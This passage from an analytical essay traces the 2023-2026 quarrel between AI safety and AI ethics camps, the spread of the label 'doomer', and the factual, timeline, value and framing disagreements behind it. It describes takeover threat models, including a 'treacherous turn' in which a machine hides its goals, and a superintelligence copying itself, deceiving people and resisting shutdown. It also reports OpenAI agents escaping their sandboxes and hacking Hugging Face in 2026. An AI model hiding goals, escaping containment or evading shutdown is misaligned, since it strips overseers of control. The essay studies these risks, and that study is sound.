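Noel Sharkey, a British professor of AI and robotics, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one". He argued that systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance were already inaccurate and prejudiced, and that looking for risks that might never exist distracted people from regulating those systems. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had made the same distraction argument against the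 March letter, and researchers later tested it in experiments.

Critics questioned the signatories' motives more harshly than in March, because this time the heads of the companies had signed. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Bender tweeted that "AI bros" scream "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from practices such as data theft and wasteful energy use.

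The claim that talk of extinction helps AI companies is separate from the claim that people talk about extinction for that reason. According to Bristow and colleagues, such talk could make the product look powerful, attract investors and recruits, and encourage rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. All of this could be true even if every signatory were sincere. The claim about motive explains Altman's signature better than that of Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner. Bristow and colleagues say some ethics researchers wanted safety researchers to admit only that such talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real.

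### June to August: Nature, and two camps with names

In June the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive, and that discussing and containing actual risks was. The editors also thought that the focus on extinction let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation, and encouraged a race to build the most powerful systems.

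Two academics, Price and Connelly (2023), replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*, pointing out that the question was by then under discussion in the White House and Downing Street. The paper's abstract calls the editorial "a serious failure of judgement" because an influential journal ought to consider what happens if it is wrong. Ignoring Nature's editors if they are right wastes some attention, while following them if they are wrong leaves the world unprepared for a catastrophe. An ethics researcher could answer that wasted attention is no small matter for people whom a biased system turns down for work, and that the same argument would justify taking any imaginable disaster seriously. So the reply shows that the editors needed to say how unlikely they thought extinction was, but it does not settle how much attention the risk deserves.

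The editorial is the clearest case of one side telling the other to be quiet. Häggström links a surge of such complaints to the March and May documents. The nearest equivalent he quotes from the other side is Hinton's remark that AI replacing humanity is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, though these "need to be confronted urgently". Hinton ranks the two problems but does not ask anyone to stop working on either. Bristow and colleagues record, however, that some safety researchers dismissed the ethics side's concerns as "pet issues", and that some gloated over the media attention they themselves were getting.

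Many people fitted neither side. In July, BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, organised a letter that rejected both the doomsday predictions and the pause, calling the pause unrealistic and helpful to bad actors (Fortune, 2023). Andrew Ng, the researcher who had joked about overpopulation on Mars, wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the scientists who had signed in May but did not understand their concern. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for discussing extinction and present harms together.

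Commentators nevertheless described two camps. The March letter had made that easier by citing the parrots paper in its notes without asking Bender and her coauthors whether they agreed with the letter's conclusion. The reply then attributed the whole letter to longtermism, which made the signatories look like members of a movement. By July, Bender was complaining about people who called one group "AI Safety" and the other "AI ethics" and treated them as two sides of a debate. In the post that OODA Loop republished, she also described two groups: people who worry about AI going rogue and destroying humanity, and people who address "actual harms".

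Rebecca Johnson, who took part in what she calls the "AI Twitter wars" of 2023, recalls in *Measuring the Machine* that the factions "closed ranks" and left little room for dialogue. Johnson was on the ethics side of some of these disputes, though she thinks most people on both sides meant well. In their account of the conflict, Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals, and did not name the people who had commented on their drafts, because the topic was too sensitive. This is evidence of hostility, or at least of fear of it, but it does not show that opinions were far apart. Bristow and colleagues believe that traditional and social media both exaggerate the conflict.

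### October: who was left out of Bletchley Park

On 4 September the British government announced that the first global AI Safety Summit would be held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* says the summit was to focus on the grave risks of "frontier AI", meaning systems more capable than any then in use.

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested about the AI summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn, a campaigner at Connected by Data, lists the signatories in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). They include Amnesty International, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO. The signatories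 called the summit a "closed door event" that had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. Their examples of harm were an algorithm that fires someone and a lender that judges people by their postcode.

Their main demand was to be included. They objected that the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, but they did not call those risks imaginary, as Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had called the digital minds. In the full text, which the TUC published, they wrote that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". They also claimed the disputed word for themselves, arguing that making AI "truly safe" meant tackling issues like theirs.

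The remarks about motives were milder too, and some were now aimed at the state as well as at companies. The letter noted that companies building frontier systems were trying to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group criticized the state because British public bodies were already using AI in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias. Damini Satija of Amnesty International (2023) pointed out that Sunak had just promoted AI tools to "clamp down on benefit fraudsters".

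Five days before the civil society letter, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published a letter asking for three American policies to deal with both present harms and emerging threats. The institute had argued in March that the two aims were compatible.

On 31 October, the day before ministers and executives met at Bletchley Park, the three organisations that had coordinated the civil society letter were due to speak at a separate forum at the Wellcome Collection in London.

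## Who gets called a doomer, 2023 to 2026

The quarrels of 2023 brought the word "doomer" to a mass audience. People had already used it for almost two decades in arguments about oil and climate. Its meaning changed when they began using it in arguments about AI, and it came to cover more people. By September 2026 a news agency was applying it to the head of one of the largest AI companies.

### From oil to AI

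In the mid-2000s, people on internet forums argued about "peak oil", the point after which world oil production would fall for good. In February 2005 a member of one forum asked the others to classify its best-known posters as optimists, moderates or doomers. Moderates expected serious effects that people would survive, while doomers thought it was "all over for the human race".

A doomer in this sense was a fatalist, and people in the movement disagreed about whether to accept the name. When one forum member adopted it, another objected that somebody who had written a book and hundreds of posts was "a fighter, not a doomer". *The Origins of Peak Oil Doomerism* (Big Gav, 2009) quotes the writer Toby Hemenway, who admitted that peak-oil people "chafe at the label of doomer" although many had an apocalyptic bent.

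People in the climate debate began using the word "doomer" around 2019. Some readers of Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability who argued that civilisation would unavoidably break down, called themselves climate doomers. The climate scientist Michael Mann replied that Bendell's "doomist framing" would lead to the same inaction as denying climate change. On the message board 4chan, meanwhile, users drew the Doomer as a man in his twenties who had "simply stopped trying".

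In AI arguments the word lost most of that fatalism. Signers of the March 2023 letter wanted a pause, which makes sense only if the danger is avoidable. The AI researcher François Chollet came closer to the old meaning when he described people so sure that AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years that they had stopped saving for retirement, The Decoder reported. He compared "AI doomers" to "singularitarians", some of whom don't save either, because they expect AI to bring an age of abundance.

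### Accelerationists and boosters

"Accelerationism" began as a philosophical term. In the 1970s French philosophers speculated that forces within capitalism could be turned against it, and the British philosopher Nick Land later argued for intensifying capitalism and technological change until they transformed society. In May 2022 four pseudonymous writers published a newsletter on "effective accelerationism", a name that plays on "effective altruism". Forbes later identified one of them as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

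Followers of e/acc generally consider existential risk from AI negligible, and say that if it were real, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a regulator could. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. In 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

"Booster" is an ordinary word for someone who promotes something enthusiastically, and critics had applied it to technology investors before the AI boom. Disconnect, a blog critical of the industry, called Andreessen's firm one of the "biggest boosters of crypto hype" before mocking its new enthusiasm for AI.

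### Andreessen's broad use of the word

Andreessen (2023) published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He rejected the fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality, but accepted the fear that it will help bad people do bad things.

The essay applies "doomer" to people who hold any of the first three. Extinction is the "original AI doomer risk", and people who worry about hate speech and misinformation are another "kind of doomer". The essay also mentions "automation-kills-jobs doomers", whose view economists would recognise as the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. Andreessen also wrote that AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". By this usage Gebru and Yudkowsky are both doomers, although Gebru agrees with Andreessen that godlike machines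 are imaginary. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, repeated the broad meaning in the press, listing the fear of hate speech and misinformation among the "doomer" myths that the essay attacked.

Andreessen called the fear of extinction a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that because it never evolved to fight for survival, it has no more reason to kill anyone than a toaster has. But Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine pursue a badly chosen goal very competently, whether or not it is alive. Andreessen also asked what observation would prove the fear wrong and how anyone would know the danger was getting close, which is a harder objection to dismiss.

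The essay spends as long on motives. Andreessen borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would gain from rules that keep out new competitors. Andreessen then counted some of the Baptists as bootleggers because universities, think tanks or activist groups pay them. That standard would discredit almost everyone who studies a danger for a living, as well as any investor who profits when AI spreads. The writer Alan Jacobs, who like Andreessen doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, annotated the essay and found that one of its links led to Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI and some causes for concern.

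### LeCun's position

The best-known scientist on Andreessen's side of the extinction debate was LeCun, then at Meta. In May 2023 LeCun was calling people who warned of severe and imminent risk "professional scaremongers". On 29 October Tegmark, who had organised the March letter, publicly asked him for "arguments rather than acronyms" and wrote that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the case for existential risk (DailyAI reprinted the post). LeCun replied that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying", and that the greater danger was a few companies controlling AI, Futurism reported.

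Days later, TheWrap's column *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* welcomed LeCun's attack and one by Andrew Ng, who had called licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea". The headline used "AI Doomers" as a plain name for their opponents.

LeCun has since left Meta to found a company, AMI Labs, but his view of extinction has not changed. In an interview that Fortune published in October 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about it, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that he also called Amodei "completely deluded" and effective altruism "super toxic".

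Much of the interview concerned an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026), a fuller account in Italian, gives LeCun's explanation. He said the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and got out because the company had left holes in their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. He considers such incidents entirely preventable. A safety researcher could accept all of this and still worry, because a system that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted is the problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* illustrated with a cleaning robot. The two would then disagree about whether engineers can keep closing the holes as the agents improve.

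LeCun still fears that big companies will use regulation to shut out small ones. He has also said that telling people AI could kill them is the worst marketing campaign imaginable. A columnist at Big Technology argued similarly in September 2026 that the warnings were too costly to be a sales trick, since they could lead to pauses that hurt AI companies' revenue and stock market listings. LeCun's two complaints are compatible, because frightening the public could hurt the industry as a whole and still help its largest firms if the resulting rules are too expensive for their rivals.

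### The OpenAI board, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Press accounts explained the crisis as a fight between "doomers" on the board and "boomers" around Altman. But Altman had signed the extinction statement less than six months earlier, so he would also count as a doomer if the word means someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

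The board said it had dismissed Altman because he was not consistently candid with it. In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review, so it isn't conclusive, and some of the directors did have ties to effective altruism. But the two labels implied that the cause was a disagreement about the future of humanity, when the dispute may have been mostly about Altman's honesty. That interpretation was still appearing in September 2026, when an article from the news agency AFP, published by Africanews, described an "in-house coup" led by "safety-focused colleagues".

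### How people responded to the label

Some people reject the word. Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that being called a doomer made him very angry. His father had died of a disease that became far more treatable a few years later, and Amodei said he understood the benefits of AI better than the people who accused him of wanting to hold it back.

Others proposed a better name. Andreessen reported, with some amusement, that people worried about extinction wanted to call their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism" because "AI safety" and "alignment" had come to cover too much. A few accept the insult. "I guess I'm an 'AI doomer and safetyist'", a commenter wrote on a podcast's website, before giving AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. The inner quotation marks suggest that the commenter was accepting other people's label without endorsing it. These single cases don't show which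 response is most common.

### The maps of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei and other chief executives then called for slower development, and news organisations published guides to who was on which side.

AFP's guide, which the South African broadcaster eNCA also ran, has three groups: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle of large companies such as Google and Microsoft. TPR carried a guide from the American public radio network NPR, in which Katie McQue rejected the idea of two opposing sides and described at least six factions. She used "doomer" only to report that rival factions "derisively" apply it to effective altruists.

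| | AFP guide, in Africanews | NPR guide, in TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Doomer | Effective altruist |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer | Effective altruist |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Doomer | "Safetyist" |
| Marc Andreessen | Accelerationist | Tech right |
| Steve Bannon | Absent | Populist right |
| Timnit Gebru | Absent | AI ethics |

AFP's guide names no ethics researchers. Its groups differ over how fast to build AI and how much to regulate it, and most of the people in them run, fund or used to work for technology companies. Someone who wants courts to punish a biased hiring program fits none of these groups. Even the middle group consists of companies, so a reader could assume that the missing ethics researchers agree with one of the camps.

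In her guide, McQue gave AI ethics its own heading, with Gebru as its leading voice. She distinguished effective altruists from safetyists mainly by saying that effective altruists pay for safety work and safetyists do it, but she listed Yudkowsky and Amodei, who both do safety work, among the effective altruists.

*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), by Schneier and a co-author, divides the camps by whether they talk about safety, ethics, or security and economics. Its Korean translation, SBS's *인공지능 전쟁에 참전한 세력들 모두가 추구하는 그것*, names Hinton and Bengio as doomsayers and contrasts them with "reformers", including Gebru and Buolamwini. In this 2023 account, the doomsayers' opponents are people worried about present harms. AFP's guide leaves that group out and presents investors and a chip maker as the opponents. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) likewise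 sets one chief executive, Amodei, against another, Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* sorts people by their position on AI policy. It puts Amodei under "slow down", Hassabis "in the middle", and Altman and Musk among those who have "shifted". The newspaper chose people who build AI, fund it or decide whether governments step in, which favours executives and officials over academic critics.

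"Doomer" is no longer the only insult. After Coxon's resignation, the American Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", which used the name of a charitable movement as a label for an opponent.

### What a moving label can show

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people on social media or in the news use "doomer", "accelerationist" or "booster" about AI, or whom they apply these labels to. The history above therefore relies on prominent examples, which over-represent people who write manifestos. A useful study would take a dated sample of posts and articles and record who applied each label to whom, whether they meant it as an insult, and what the target had said.

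Even a good count of doomers would be a poor measure of beliefs, because the total depends on the threshold for the label. Suppose 5 out of 100 researchers put p(doom) above 50%, 35 put it between 10% and 50%, and the other 60 put it lower. A journalist who reserves "doomer" for the first group would count 5. Lowering the threshold to 10% would raise the count to 40 without any researcher changing their mind. Both thresholds seem to be in use. In autumn 2026 Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, called Yudkowsky the "godfather of the 'doomer' camp", while AFP applied the label to people ranging from Yudkowsky to a man who sells AI.

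People can also change their position while keeping the same label. According to The New York Times, Altman favoured regulating powerful models in 2023, had softened that position by mid-2025, and in September 2026 agreed with Amodei that development should slow down. AFP's guide from the same month places Altman's company in the cautious middle. Unlike the label, his dated public statements show these shifts, at least in what he was willing to say.

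A change in who gets called a doomer is better evidence about the people using the label than about the opinions of the people given it. When Andreessen put ethicists and extinction theorists under one word, he showed that he was grouping people by whether they wanted to restrict AI. AFP's choice of Amodei suggests that by 2026 a public call to slow down was enough for someone to be called a doomer, even if they were building the technology. If one speaker kept to a stated definition and still found more doomers each year, that would be some evidence that opinions had changed.

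## Facts, timelines, values or framing: the arguments compared

People who call each other doomers and boosters may disagree about facts, timelines, values or framing. They may disagree about whether advanced AI will pursue goals of its own and whether people could shut it down, or about when it will arrive. They may hold different values, especially about how much people who don't exist yet should count. Or they may frame risk differently, as either probability multiplied by severity or a matter of who holds power over whom. Evidence could in principle settle disputes about facts or timelines, but not about values or framing.

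### Facts: would it have its own goals, and could people stop it?

Häggström's short case for worry is that people can build machines far better than themselves at everything that matters in a struggle for control, that they may do so soon, and that the machines' goals will differ from human goals unless people take great care. He supports the first claim by noting that evolution produced the human brain through a crude local search. He thinks it would be bizarre if that search had happened to find the best possible mind.

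For the claim about goals, he relies on Bostrom's argument that a highly capable machine could have almost any goal and would resist attempts to switch it off. He finds it especially frightening that a machine whose goals conflicted with its makers' would have reason to hide this until it was strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Good behaviour during testing would then be weak evidence of safety.

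The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass us is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to think about one's goals and drop a bad one, while the claim that a highly intelligent machine could want nothing but paperclips is only about skill at achieving goals. They argued that a machine with general intelligence should be able to work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong.

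Häggström (2021) defended the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He later summed up his reply by saying that the objection confuses facts with values, because a machine could know that people think killing is wrong without sharing their view. That seems right, but it shows only that dangerous goals are possible. To argue that they are likely, Häggström adds that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals put human welfare first. But developers don't pick goals at random, so the likelihood depends on how well their training methods work.

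Other critics accept that a machine might have bad goals but doubt that it could act on them. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected critics' arguments from interviews and opinion pieces, wrote out their premises and tested each one, because they found that critics of existential risk had mostly published in the media rather than in academic journals. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the team wasn't neutral. Of the three arguments they chose, the distraction argument concerns the effects of talking about AI, and the other two concern AI itself.

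One argument against the risk of human extinction from AI is known as the checkpoints argument. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2023 Blake Richards and three other scientists developed the idea, arguing that a superintelligence would want to keep people alive because it would need them to supply its electricity, chips and data centres. It could do without them only in a fully automated economy, and people would have many chances to stop before they built one.

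Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will reach such checkpoints, but doubt that the later ones would help. A superintelligence could copy itself to many places, break into weapons systems, earn money on financial markets, and embed itself so deeply in power grids that shutting it down would hurt everyone. Häggström points out that it would not need robots if it was good enough at deceiving people to get them to act for it.

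Swoboda and colleagues find it more promising to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, but this requires developers to recognise such a system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that large models have developed abilities that nobody predicted, and that no laboratory joined the pause in 2023.

Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a machine that outperforms people in virtually every domain could outwit whoever was trying to unplug it. The checkpoints argument is stronger for earlier systems, which would be good at some tasks and bad at others, so a clumsy attempt to escape would be a warning. How many warnings people get depends on how long that intermediate stage lasts, which is a question about timelines.

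The remaining argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice. On this view, people should work on those failings, as they have reason to do anyway, and needn't devote much to scenarios of AI takeover. LeCun reasons this way when he explains the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents by the holes the company had left in their sandboxes. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups could each do something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination, and it would then be hard to say which of them was careless. If failing to coordinate also counts as a human failing, they argue, then so does every technological disaster, and the argument no longer helps anyone decide what to work on. They do accept that fixing familiar failings would reduce many serious risks.

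These exchanges reflect a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers accuse the safety side of assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, while safety researchers accuse the ethics side of dismissing catastrophes without sound arguments. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so any estimate of the risk depends on a chain of reasoning, and people differ in how far they trust such reasoning. A researcher who trusts only measurements may decline to estimate the probability of extinction, which is different from estimating it at zero.

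### Timelines: how soon?

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made what Häggström considers the most ambitious forecast of its time. She compared trends in computing with biological benchmarks such as the human brain, and her median estimate was that AI would transform the world in about three decades, with great uncertainty in both directions. By June 2024, Häggström reported, estimates were often under ten years, and people nearer San Francisco tended to give shorter ones.

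Short timelines matter most to the safety argument because of the feedback loop that I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. If AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors, there would be only a brief period in which people might learn from the mistakes of less capable systems.

Sceptics can answer that predicting a date is meaningless without agreement on what is being predicted. According to *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), researchers disagree about what AGI is as well as about its goals and risks. Other sceptics expect AI to change society over decades, as a "normal technology" like electricity. Häggström responds to all such doubts that it would be reckless to treat uncertainty as a reason to assume that powerful AI is decades away. That is fair, since an uncertain date could be early as well as late.

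Expected timelines for powerful AI determine people's positions less than either side sometimes supposes. Accelerationists often expect it soon and welcome it. Someone who expects it in 2060 could still want to start safety work now if they think the problem will take 40 years to solve.

### Values: who counts, and for how much?

Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, meaning it aims to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born. They describe the ethics agenda as egalitarian or "prioritarian", meaning it gives priority to the people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

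Longtermism is the most demanding version of the utilitarian view, because it counts the vast numbers of people who may live later. An egalitarian can answer that a woman denied medical treatment because of a biased program is a real person with a claim against whoever deployed it, and that her claim is no weaker because more people might be at stake elsewhere. The utilitarian's best reply is that extinction would kill her too. Bender, quoted by Bristow and colleagues, explains wealthy people's interest in extinction by saying that they are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first.

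Häggström cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who recalls a small share of AI professionals telling him that the world is very unfair and would be fairer if AI killed everyone. Critch is relying on his memory of conversations, so this is weak evidence of how many people think that way. It does show that two people can agree on the probability of extinction and disagree about whether it would be bad.

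Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the values behind the field are a much worse problem than a mistaken priority. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward, in different ways, to technology that frees people from biological limits, or to a future among machines and in space. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

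In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the ideals behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say racism, ableism and other eugenicist prejudices remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traces both boosters and doomers to the same TESCREAL bundle. Torres therefore distrusts even the people who want to slow AI down. According to Häggström, Torres expects them to join the accelerationists as soon as they think alignment is solved.

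Effective altruists paid for much of the field's growth, which gives this account some support. Häggström, who dislikes the theory, concedes that the company heads who signed the extinction statement raced ahead with AI development anyway.

The TESCREAL label does not describe everyone who fears a catastrophe, though, because many of them are not longtermists. Bristow and colleagues find people on the political left and right who take uncontrollable AI seriously. They add that even critics of TESCREAL recognise that it is uncertain whether AI developers and researchers hold these beliefs. Häggström, for one, no longer bases his public case on future generations. The origins of an idea also have no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off, but they have some bearing on whom to trust with building one.

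Häggström also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. They reproduced his remark that AI replacing humanity is the more serious threat but left out its last 14 words, which were about the urgency of confronting bias and discrimination.

Bristow and colleagues suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. Someone could reject the belief that AGI is humanity's destiny and still want engineers to be able to control the systems they build. Gebru and Torres's own advice that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols is compatible with that position.

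### A budget with invented numbers

An example can show how much of a quarrel over money comes from facts and how much from values. All of its numbers are invented. A foundation has $100 million and two proposals. One is an audit of biased software that decides which patients hospitals treat, and it would certainly save 1,000 lives. The other is research on controlling advanced AI, and it would remove one part in 100,000 of whatever risk of extinction exists. Eight billion people are alive. The average number of lives the control research would save, if one could run the gamble many times, is

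people counted × probability of extinction × 1/100,000.

Ana and Ben share values and count only people alive now, but Ana puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and Ben at 10%. Carla and Dev both put it at 10%, but Carla counts only people alive now, while Dev also counts a trillion people who might live later.

| | Extinction risk | People counted | Lives saved by control research, on average | Funds |
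|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 8 billion | 80 | Hospital audit |
| Ben | 10% | 8 billion | 8,000 | Control research |
| Carla | 10% | 8 billion | 8,000 | Control research |
| Dev | 10% | About 1 trillion | About 1 million | Control research |

Ana and Ben disagree about the budget despite agreeing about ethics, while Carla and Dev would approve the same budget despite a deep disagreement about ethics. If foundations faced only choices like this one, people who wanted to end the dispute should focus on the probability of extinction rather than on longtermism.

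The result depends on how many lives the audit would save. If it saved 20,000, Ana, Ben and Carla would all fund it and only Dev would refuse. Their disagreement about values, not probability, would then decide where the money went. If Ana counted future people as Dev does, she would expect the control research to save about 10,000 lives even at a probability of 0.1%, and would choose it over the original audit. When the calculation includes a trillion future lives, almost any probability is high enough to favor the research, which is one reason critics find longtermism alarming.

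Giving priority to the worst-off may not change Ben's decision. Suppose he counts each life among the poorest tenth of humanity ten times, and the audit saves only people in that tenth. The audit's score rises from 1,000 to 10,000. But a tenth of the 8,000 lives counted for the control research belong to the same group, so its score rises to 15,200 and Ben still funds it.

The fraction of the risk that the research removes matters as much as the risk itself. If Ben thought the control research removed one part in 10 million, it would save 80 lives on average by his estimate, and he would choose the audit even though he still put extinction at 10%. People publish their p(doom) far more often than their estimate of this fraction, which nobody has a good way to measure.

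### Framing: a sum or a question of power?

Everyone in the example calculates risk by multiplying a probability by a number of lives. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that "risk" also commonly means an unwanted event, the cause of that event, or its probability alone. Kasirzadeh illustrates the multiplication with a medical chatbot that gives incorrect advice 1% of the time. If the average liability claim is $500,000, the risk is $5,000 per consultation.

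The argument for multiplying is that it makes unlike things comparable. A person who refuses to multiply still has to divide the foundation's money, and nobody can check their reasoning.

The objection is that the sum leaves out who causes the harm, who suffers it and who made the decision. A program that wrongly refuses treatment to 1,000 patients at random produces the same total as one that wrongly refuses 1,000 patients from a single ethnic group, but most people would think the second much worse. Talk of risks to "humanity" can hide such differences. Garibay-Petersen and Lorimer (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, criticise prominent commentators for suggesting that AI affects everyone equally. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar objection to the way companies promote AGI. If only large corporations describe how AGI will transform everyone's lives, power without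 legitimacy determines whose values win. On this view, people should ask who gets to build AGI before asking how likely it is to kill them.

Safety researchers can accept much of this. The broad definition of existential risk already includes a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, and a machine that seized control would be accountable to no one. But the power framing can also lead to stricter conclusions than the arithmetic does, even for someone with a low p(doom). Ana, who puts the risk at 0.1%, would not spend the foundation's money on control research. She could still hold that no company has the right to expose eight billion people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of death without asking them, and want a court to stop it.

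### A gradual route to catastrophe

Much of the argument assumes that an existential catastrophe from AI would be sudden and caused by one machine. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence converting the planet into paperclips, wipes out humanity or leaves it unable to recover. Under the alternative, accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. This wouldn't require a superintelligence, and the disruptions are harms that ethics researchers already study.

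Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040 called MISTER, which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hijacked household gadgets to attack power and communication networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and distrust prevents governments from organising a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

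One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a shock would spread, but not why people could never recover from it, which was the point of the objection. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, and proposes computer simulations to test the accumulative hypothesis. For now the hypothesis is a plausible story with no probability attached, though Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think it less plausible than the decisive one.

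Kasirzadeh recommends two kinds of institution, one for each hypothesis. Central control of advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, would guard against a decisive catastrophe. To guard against an accumulative one, many separate regulators would watch their own sectors and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, somebody who considers superintelligence a fantasy can still take existential risk from AI seriously, and money spent on present harms also gives some protection against catastrophe. This makes the foundation's choice closer but doesn't necessarily change it. Ben would prefer the original hospital audit only if it removed at least seven eighths as much of the extinction risk as the control research does. An ethics researcher might also dislike having work on present harms valued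 for preventing catastrophe, because a patient whom a program wrongly turns away has a complaint even if civilisation is in no danger.

### Misunderstanding, plurality or real conflict?

In the published version of his essay, a 2026 book chapter, Häggström concludes that the perceived conflict between ethics and safety rests mostly on misunderstandings. The main one is the belief that the two fields compete for a fixed pool of attention and resources. He points out that attention to one field could make people care more about the effects of AI in general, and so enlarge the pool for both.

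Häggström is probably right that some of the quarrel comes from misunderstanding. People who think that fearing AI requires longtermism have misunderstood the argument, and so have those who think that Hinton doesn't care about bias. But Ana and Ben understand each other perfectly and still want to spend the money differently. Häggström also calls the question of whether existential risk is real perhaps even more crucial than that of competition, and someone who answers no may understand him and still disagree.

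Häggström explains the ethics researchers' answer partly through psychology. He suggests that those who open their talks with jokes about the Terminator films may have come to believe the jokes, and that people who see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups struggle to understand a danger that threatens everybody. He labels this speculation. Gebru and Torres similarly explain the other side's fear of superintelligence by its intellectual origins. Both explanations could be correct without showing whether the danger is real.

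Bristow and colleagues conclude that views on AI are varied rather than split into two camps. People also disagree about whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether openly released models are dangerous, how much individuals should control the AI systems they use, and whether AI companies threaten democracy. Many people, on this account, hold combinations of views that fit neither camp. Such people surely exist, but it is unclear how common they are. Bristow and colleagues allow that positions on these questions may correlate with the divide between the camps. If the correlation were strong, there would still be two camps, with some exceptions.

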